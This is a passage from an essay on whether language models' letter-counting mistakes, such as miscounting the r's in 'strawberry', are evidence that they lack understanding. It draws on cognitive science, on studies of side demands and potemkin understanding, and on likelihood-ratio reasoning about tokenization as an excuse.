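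Xu and Ma's older and much weaker models are better examples of a gap between letter skill and general ability. Llama 3 solved 79% of the multi-step school mathematics problems but got only 35% of the letter counts right. Phi 3 scored 82% and 39%. Some of the mathematics problems may have been in the models' training text, and the models probably wrote out their working more often for those problems than for the letter questions. Even so, anyone who judged either model's mathematical ability by its letter counting would have greatly underestimated it.

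A user who sees AI Overviews put two p's in "Google" learns very little about the models that prove theorems. Defenders of AI, in turn, can't cite those theorems as a reason to trust the next answer from AI Overviews, because it is a different system.

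## When a failure is evidence about understanding

Every argument about letter errors is an inference from what a model did to what it can or can't do. Psychologists make the same kind of inference about infants and animals, which can't explain what they know, and have developed ways to check whether a failure shows that an ability is missing.

### Competence and performance

In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky separated competence, what speakers know about their language, from performance, what they do with that knowledge. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, illustrates the difference with ordinary slips. A native speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim", and someone who gets lost in a sentence with several nested clauses knows the grammar but has run out of working memory. But an English speaker who can't follow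 a sentence in Mandarin lacks the knowledge, so we can't tell from a failure alone whether the knowledge is missing.

To find out whether a failure reflects a lack of understanding, psychologists change the test so that the suspected obstacle no longer matters. For example, babies may drop their toys because they don't know that things fall, or just because they have poor control of their hands. When researchers showed babies puppet shows, the babies stared longer at objects that floated without support than at objects resting on something, so they evidently expected unsupported objects to fall.

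The same approach can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees that grow up around people don't learn to speak, possibly because their vocal tracts can't produce the sounds. Researchers therefore placed a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, with a human family and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, even though signing doesn't depend on the vocal tract.

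Firestone wants comparisons between people and machines to meet the same standard, and takes most of his examples from image recognition. One network labelled a meaningless pattern of stripes "crossword puzzle", a mistake that makes more sense given that it had to choose from a fixed list of labels and couldn't answer "stripes". When Firestone and a colleague gave people the same kind of choice, people agreed with the network more often than chance would predict. The volunteers who did badly at handling strings in scripts they couldn't read were also working under something like a language model's limits.

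Firestone also describes a failure that excuses like these don't explain. Researchers trained nine image-recognition networks to judge whether two simple shapes were the same or different. The networks easily learned other relations, such as whether two shapes touch, but stayed at or near chance on this one. The images were easy to make out, there were only two possible answers, and even ducklings can do similar tasks. On one version, people needed six examples, while the best network was no better than chance after a million. Firestone concludes that these networks probably lacked the ability, but says a different test might still reveal it.

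### What a test demands besides the ability

Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, measured how much side demands can hide a model's abilities. A side demand is a challenge in a test that is separate from the ability the test is supposed to measure. Putting a sum in a story adds a side demand to an arithmetic test, because the person or model also has to understand the story. Using bigger numbers makes the test harder without adding a side demand, because the extra difficulty is still arithmetic.

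They tested 13 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters on four abilities, each in two ways:

| Ability | More side demands | Fewer side demands |
|---|---|---|
| Completing a pattern of digits | Write the missing digits | Compare the probabilities of set answers |
| Resisting a tempting wrong answer | Write the answer | Compare the probabilities of the right and the tempting answer |
| Predicting the last word of a passage | Answer a question about which word comes next | Measure the probability of the word itself |
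| Recognising correct grammar | Say which of two sentences is better | Compare the probabilities of the two sentences |

The models generally did worse on the versions with more side demands. The gap was wider for smaller models, and the trend was statistically significant for every ability except resisting a tempting answer. Hu and Frank also tested one model on digit patterns and word prediction at ten points during its training. Both abilities appeared earlier in training when tested in the easier format.

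Guessing complicates the first two comparisons. A model can luckily choose the right answer from a short list but will hardly ever write it by luck, so a small model that knows nothing would show a gap too. The grammar comparison is fairer because guessing scores 50% either way. To answer "Which of the following two sentences is more grammatically correct in English?", a model has to understand a question about grammar. Some models that could barely do this still tended to assign a higher probability to the correct sentence.

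Whether something is a side demand depends on what the test is meant to measure. If we ask how many r's are in "strawberry" to find out whether a model knows what strawberries are, both spelling and counting are side demands. If we want to know whether it can count letters, producing the spelling is part of the ability being tested. The same wrong answer can therefore be poor evidence about one ability and good evidence about another.

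### Excusing people but not machines

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, define competence as a system's computational capacity to meet a task's standard under ideal conditions, and performance as how closely its behaviour actually meets that standard. They define competence without using the word "knowledge" so that we can apply the term to a machine without first deciding whether machines know things.

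A student who cheats can pass an exam without understanding the subject, and an anxious student can fail despite understanding it. Researchers allow for both possibilities when they study people. Millière and Rathkopf argue that researchers studying language models almost always allow only for the first, warning that a good score may not show real ability but treating a bad score as showing that the ability is missing. They suspect that this comes from a reasonable wish to avoid seeing human qualities in machines, but they consider it a bias, which they call auxiliary oversight, unless someone can justify the difference in treatment.

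Researchers found that people handled the grammar of sentences with nested clauses better than language models did. But the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had received only the test. When Andrew Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

Besides side demands, Millière and Rathkopf describe two other things that can hide an ability. One is that a model may not have enough computation before it answers. They cite a model that can repeat its internal processing before producing a word. It had to fill the gap in a sentence about someone who needed larger jars because the "____ were too big". After a few repetitions it rated "jars" the likelier answer, but after more it switched to "glow sticks", which is correct. A model that miscounts letters when it answers at once but counts them correctly when it keeps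 a running total fits this description.

A different mechanism can also interfere with the right one. Researchers trained a small network on modular addition, which wraps around like the hours on a clock. The network learned a general method, but answers it had memorised earlier kept interfering with its results for a while. A stock answer such as "two" could similarly interfere with a letter count, though nobody has shown this for the strawberry question.

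Critics and defenders of language models have already argued about whether trouble with counting can explain failures on tests of analogy. In one kind of puzzle, ABC becomes ABE, and the model has to change MNO in the same way. Language models did well at these, but Lewis and Mitchell found that their scores fell when the alphabet was scrambled, and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the scrambled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which models did badly without a tool such as Python. Millière and Rathkopf think this could explain the drop. The reply is fair because it can be tested. If models could count the positions with Python and still got the scrambled puzzles wrong, trouble with counting would not explain their failure.

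Millière and Rathkopf also warn against assuming that a model which succeeds at a task lacks the ability because its method differs from people's. They call this assumption mechanistic chauvinism. A model that had learned a general method for addition could add, however strange the method looked to us, whereas one that had only memorised a list of sums couldn't, because it would fail on any sum outside the list.

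The same reasoning applies to a language model that counts r's by adding up the number it has stored for each token. By Millière and Rathkopf's standard, such a model could count letters, because its method would give the right count for any word, including a newly invented one. It wouldn't matter that no person counts letters that way, or that the stored numbers are a kind of memorised list.

### How much one error should count

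A wrong answer can be strong evidence, weak evidence or practically none. The likelihood ratio measures this by comparing how probable the error is under each of two hypotheses:

$$\text{likelihood ratio}=\frac{P(\text{error}\mid\text{the model does not understand})}{P(\text{error}\mid\text{the model understands})}$$

Multiplying the odds we started with by this ratio gives the odds we should have after seeing the error. Here "understands" means that the model grasps the question and knows how to count. The numbers in this example are invented for illustration, and the starting odds are even:

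| | Letters visible | Letters hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an error if it understands | 0.02 | 0.60 |
| Chance of an error if it does not | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Likelihood ratio | 35 | About 1.2 |
| Odds against understanding after one error | 35 to 1 | 1.2 to 1 |
| Probability that it understands | 3% | 46% |

When the letters are visible, one error lowers the probability that the model understands from 50% to 3%. When they are hidden, the same error lowers it only to 46%, because a model that does understand would make that error much more often.

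A known cause therefore weakens the evidence only to the extent that it would also produce the error in a model that understands. A headache can explain a few careless slips in an exam, but not a failure to answer any question on half the syllabus, because students who know the material can usually write something about it even with a headache. If hidden letters made an understanding model fail only 10% of the time, the likelihood ratio would be 7, and a single error would still bring the probability of understanding down to 12.5%. The argument about tokenization is about where that failure rate lies between 2% and 60%, and the rate will vary by model and question.

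Hidden letters make correct answers less informative too. In the example, a right answer with the letters visible favours understanding by 0.98 to 0.30, or about 3.3 to 1. With the letters hidden, this falls to 0.40 to 0.30, or 1.3 to 1. Anyone who dismisses wrong counts because the letters are hidden should therefore treat a new model's correct count as only weak evidence of understanding.

The calculation also shows what is reasonable about the double standard that Millière and Rathkopf describe. Suppose everything else we know about a colleague makes us a thousand to one sure that she understands English and can count. If she miscounts the letters of a word in plain view, the ratio of 35 lowers those odds only to about 29 to 1, so we excuse her. It's reasonable to start with lower odds for a language model, but not to ignore an obstacle that would have made even a model that understands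 fail.

Screenshots that people choose to post are even weaker evidence. If 200 people each try a different word, a model that miscounts only 2% of words has about a 98% chance of giving at least one of them a wrong answer. The chance is barely higher for a model that understands nothing, so the ratio of the two probabilities is close to 1, even when the letters are visible.

Ten wrong answers aren't necessarily ten times as much evidence as one. If a model answers quickly without spelling out the words, its errors may all have the same cause, and after the first few we should expect more whether or not it understands.

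The numbers would be very different if "understands" meant knowing what words mean. You can count the o's in "logomachy" without knowing that it means an argument about words, and knowing the meaning hardly makes you more likely to count correctly. The ratio would therefore be close to 1, even with the letters visible.

### Odd mistakes and shallow successes

Philosophers disagree about how far to excuse strange failures. In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) defend about the most generous position, that systems like ChatGPT are complete linguistic and cognitive agents that understand questions, hold beliefs and make plans. They start from the ordinary observation that when we ask ChatGPT for the capital of France and it tells us, we can see that it understood the question. They think we should need a good reason to withdraw that description.

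Cappelen and Dever think mistakes are seldom a reason to conclude that something has no mind. Eight-year-olds contradict themselves, make things up and sometimes walk away in the middle of a conversation, but nobody concludes that they have no minds. Cappelen and Dever consider three ways a critic could argue that language models are worse than children. The models may fail too often, too wildly, or at things that are too easy.

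Cappelen and Dever compare someone who gets 3477 plus 2508 slightly wrong with someone who says that 1 plus 1 is 3. The second mistake makes us doubt that the person can add, but the first hardly does. Letter errors seem to be of the second kind. They reply that what is easy for a system depends on the conditions it has adapted to. People looking at the hollow side of a mask see a face that bulges outwards, because nearly all the faces they have seen did. We call this an illusion and don't conclude that they can't see. Language models developed under different conditions from ours, so a situation that is normal for us may be abnormal for them.

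This defence works well for letter questions, because the tokenizer is a specific and well-understood difference in conditions. It works less well where Cappelen and Dever have to guess at the conditions. They once got an answer from ChatGPT saying that someone named Dave Yeates had walked across the English Channel in about five hours. They suggest that ChatGPT may have such a strong compulsion to do as it's told that it invents answers to questions that have none. But a critic who doubts that ChatGPT has any character traits has no reason to accept that it has this compulsion.

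They handle another case better. In a well-known puzzle, a farmer has to take a fox, a chicken and a bag of grain across a river in a small boat. When they made the boat big enough for everything, ChatGPT still gave the usual solution with several crossings. When they told it to read carefully and not assume it knew the puzzle, it put everything in the boat. This result fits the explanation that ChatGPT had answered too hastily, which implied that a warning would help.

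An error is evidence of a missing capacity whenever it is more likely without the capacity than with it, so Cappelen and Dever go too far when they call it a fallacy to treat poor performance as such evidence. They seem to accept the point when they grant that a runner who never finishes a mile in under ten minutes is hard to take seriously as an Olympic athlete. They also say that their argument is not a "blank check", and exclude the old chat program Eliza because it was so inflexible. They offer no general rule for when failures should make us stop attributing an ability, but they recommend asking which description explains more. It makes sense to credit a safecracker with a narrower skill if he can open mechanical and digital locks but not biometric ones, though a single slip of his drill wouldn't justify that.

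Others, including Millière and Buckner (2026) in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, argue that understanding has to survive trivial changes to a task. A skeptic can accept that language models produce new text and still say that they succeed only on tasks that resemble their training examples. If a model fails when a few words are changed, it was probably relying on familiarity and not on the structure of the problem. Millière and Buckner agree that a model that passes a test but fails trivial variations of it doesn't have the competence the test was meant to measure. They add that other failures may be due to obstacles unrelated to that competence.

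Demanding robustness is reasonable, since we judge students the same way. A student who can solve an equation only when the unknown is called x hasn't learned algebra. Similarly, it seems right not to credit a chatbot with being able to count letters if it counts the r's correctly in "strawberry" but not in "cranberry".

However, a change that seems trivial to us may significantly alter the model's input. One extra space stopped GPT-2 from completing a proverb because it turned the prompt into an unfamiliar sequence of tokens. We therefore need to check what a change did to the input before we treat the result as evidence of shallow understanding. Tokenization doesn't explain the mistake about the farmer's boat, though. The sentence saying that the boat was big enough was in ordinary words, and ChatGPT responded to a similar sentence when told to be careful.

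It is also unclear how much robustness to require, since people would fail an absolute standard too. Readers miss the f in "of", for example. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, Buckner uses the term "anthropofabulation" for scoring machines against an exaggerated idea of what people can do. Cappelen and Dever note that people, too, find some facts easier to recall in one direction than in the other. GPT-4 correctly answered 79% of questions like "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?" but only 33% of questions like "Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son?", and a person who has heard of only one of the two might well show the same difference. A fair test of robustness would give people the same variations and measure how much their scores fall.

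### Exams written for people

Defenders of language models often cite the exams they pass. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) questions that evidence with an argument that looks much like the defenders' own argument about letters. An exam can ask only a few of the possible questions about a subject. It works for people because they misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables, rather than five, seven and five, will get the definition wrong and write every haiku wrong in the same way. A few well-chosen questions are enough to catch such mistakes.

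Mancoridis and colleagues put this formally. An interpretation $f$ of a concept sorts every relevant piece of text into valid and invalid uses, and $f^*$ is the correct interpretation. Let $\mathcal{F}_h$ be all the interpretations that people might have. A set of questions $S$ is a keystone if nobody with a wrong interpretation could answer all of it correctly:

$$f\in\mathcal{F}_h\ \text{ and }\ f(x)=f^*(x)\ \text{for every }x\in S\quad\Longrightarrow\quad f=f^*$$

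The guarantee covers only interpretations in $\mathcal{F}_h$. A model that misunderstands a concept in a way no person would may still answer the whole keystone correctly. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages of Russian legend. In their opening example, GPT-4o correctly explains the ABAB rhyme scheme, fills a gap in a poem with a word that doesn't rhyme, and then recognises that it doesn't.

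To see how common this is, they asked seven models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. They then had the models use the concepts they had defined correctly. The potemkin rate is the share of wrong answers, doubled in tests where guessing would be right half the time, so that 1 means no better than chance:

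| Test | Potemkin rate | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Judge whether something is an example of the concept | 0.55 | About 28% |
| Write an example that meets certain conditions | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit an example so that it does or doesn't fit | 0.40 | 40% |
| Grade answers to related questions (automated) | 0.62 | 31% |

For the automated test, Mancoridis and colleagues took MMLU exam questions that a model had answered correctly and had it write five related questions for each. The model answered these, sometimes with instructions to make a slight mistake, and then graded its own answers without being told which were supposed to be wrong. Every grade that didn't match whether the answer was supposed to be right or wrong counted against the model. They regard the resulting score of 0.62 as a lower bound, since the test misses mistakes that the model makes unintentionally and then marks as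 correct.

These numbers make it hard to treat a correct definition as proof that a model can use a concept, but it is less clear whether they show a lack of understanding. Mancoridis and colleagues didn't give the same tasks to people. They offer examples of mistakes that they think nobody who understood the concept would make, but people who can define a Shakespearean sonnet don't always write a good one on demand, especially if it must contain a particular word. For the psychological biases, the right answer was the majority view of a small group of experts about posts from an internet forum, and a person who understood the bias could disagree with them.

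Some of the tasks also have the same problem as letter questions, because tokens show neither the letters in words nor how words sound. Haiku, slant rhyme, Shakespearean sonnets and anapests (two unstressed syllables followed by a stressed one) all depend on sound. A defender could therefore blame tokenization for some of the failures in literature, but not for those in game theory, where a model had to recognise, for example, whether a player's strategy was always the best one.

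Mancoridis and colleagues infer that a model lacks a concept from its failures to use it, an inference that Millière and Rathkopf say we shouldn't make automatically. The 0.62 is a lower bound on how often the models went wrong in that test, not on how often they misunderstood something, because it also counts careless slips. But Mancoridis and colleagues' argument about exams doesn't depend on the exact rate. It requires only that models could fail in ways that people don't, and letter errors are an example.

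This creates a difficulty for anyone who wants to discount letter errors but accept exam results at face value. A letter question is a poor test of a language model because models differ from people in how they take in text. An exam may be a poor test because models differ from people in how they get things wrong, and in how much they have read. Suppose that a student who understands economics passes an exam with probability 0.95, and one who doesn't passes with probability 0.05. A pass is then strong evidence, with a ratio of 19. If a model that doesn't understand economics could pass half the time, because it has seen many similar questions, the ratio falls to 1.9. (These numbers are invented too.)

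Many critics warn that a model can pass an exam for the wrong reasons. This warning implies that a score is not a direct measure of ability, so they should also consider whether a model can fail a question about the letters in a word for the wrong reasons. Millière and Rathkopf write that successes and failures both offer "only defeasible evidence", meaning evidence that further facts can overturn.

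Both sides can still use some evidence. Tests with new material and well-chosen variations are harder to pass from memory, and a model can't solve an open problem by remembering the answer.

### When "it is only tokenization" fails

Critics can reasonably complain that tokenization has become an all-purpose excuse. If a defender blames it for every mistake and credits the model with every success, no result could ever count against the model. The remedy is to say in advance what would show that the excuse is wrong. For a particular kind of error, the excuse that the letters were hidden fails if any of these is true:

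1. The model makes the error about as often when each letter arrives as a separate token and it has room to write out its steps.
2. It makes the same kind of error about as often with items that were never hidden, such as whole words in a list.
3. It had already written or spoken the letters correctly before it gave the wrong answer.
4. A comparable model that reads bytes, and has had as much practice with letters, makes the error about as often.

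Tokenization is a good explanation for many of the errors on random strings of a's and b's. Accuracy rose steeply once the letters were separate and the model could keep a running total, as we would expect if hidden letters were a large part of the problem. The remaining errors need another explanation. For letter tasks in general, the tokenization explanation does less well on the fourth test, because Bolmo, which reads bytes, did only slightly better than a token model with the same extra training. Tokenization could still matter for these tasks, but much less than people who blame it often suggest.

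A defender can legitimately offer a different excuse, such as a lack of practice with single letters, as long as it could also turn out to be wrong. If lack of practice is the cause, practice should reduce letter errors without making the model better at reasoning, and this is what happened when the token-reading Olmo 3 received extra training. If practice had made no difference, the defender would have had to give up this excuse too.

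Refuting an excuse for an error changes the likelihood ratio, making the error stronger evidence against the ability. Once we know that hidden letters didn't cause the error, they no longer raise the chance that a model with the ability would make it. That chance falls back towards the 0.02 of the example unless somebody finds another cause. The error still doesn't prove that the model lacks understanding, because another obstacle may be responsible.

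Two of the mistakes from 2026 show the difference. AI Overviews said that "enigmatic" contains an r before it spelled the word, so tokenization could have contributed to the wrong count, but not to the failure to correct it afterwards. GPT-Live-1 spelled "seventeen" aloud and then insisted several times that the word has three e's. The third test rules out tokenization as an excuse for this mistake, so the conversation is better evidence of a failure to reason than screenshots of chatbots answering "two" without first spelling "strawberry".
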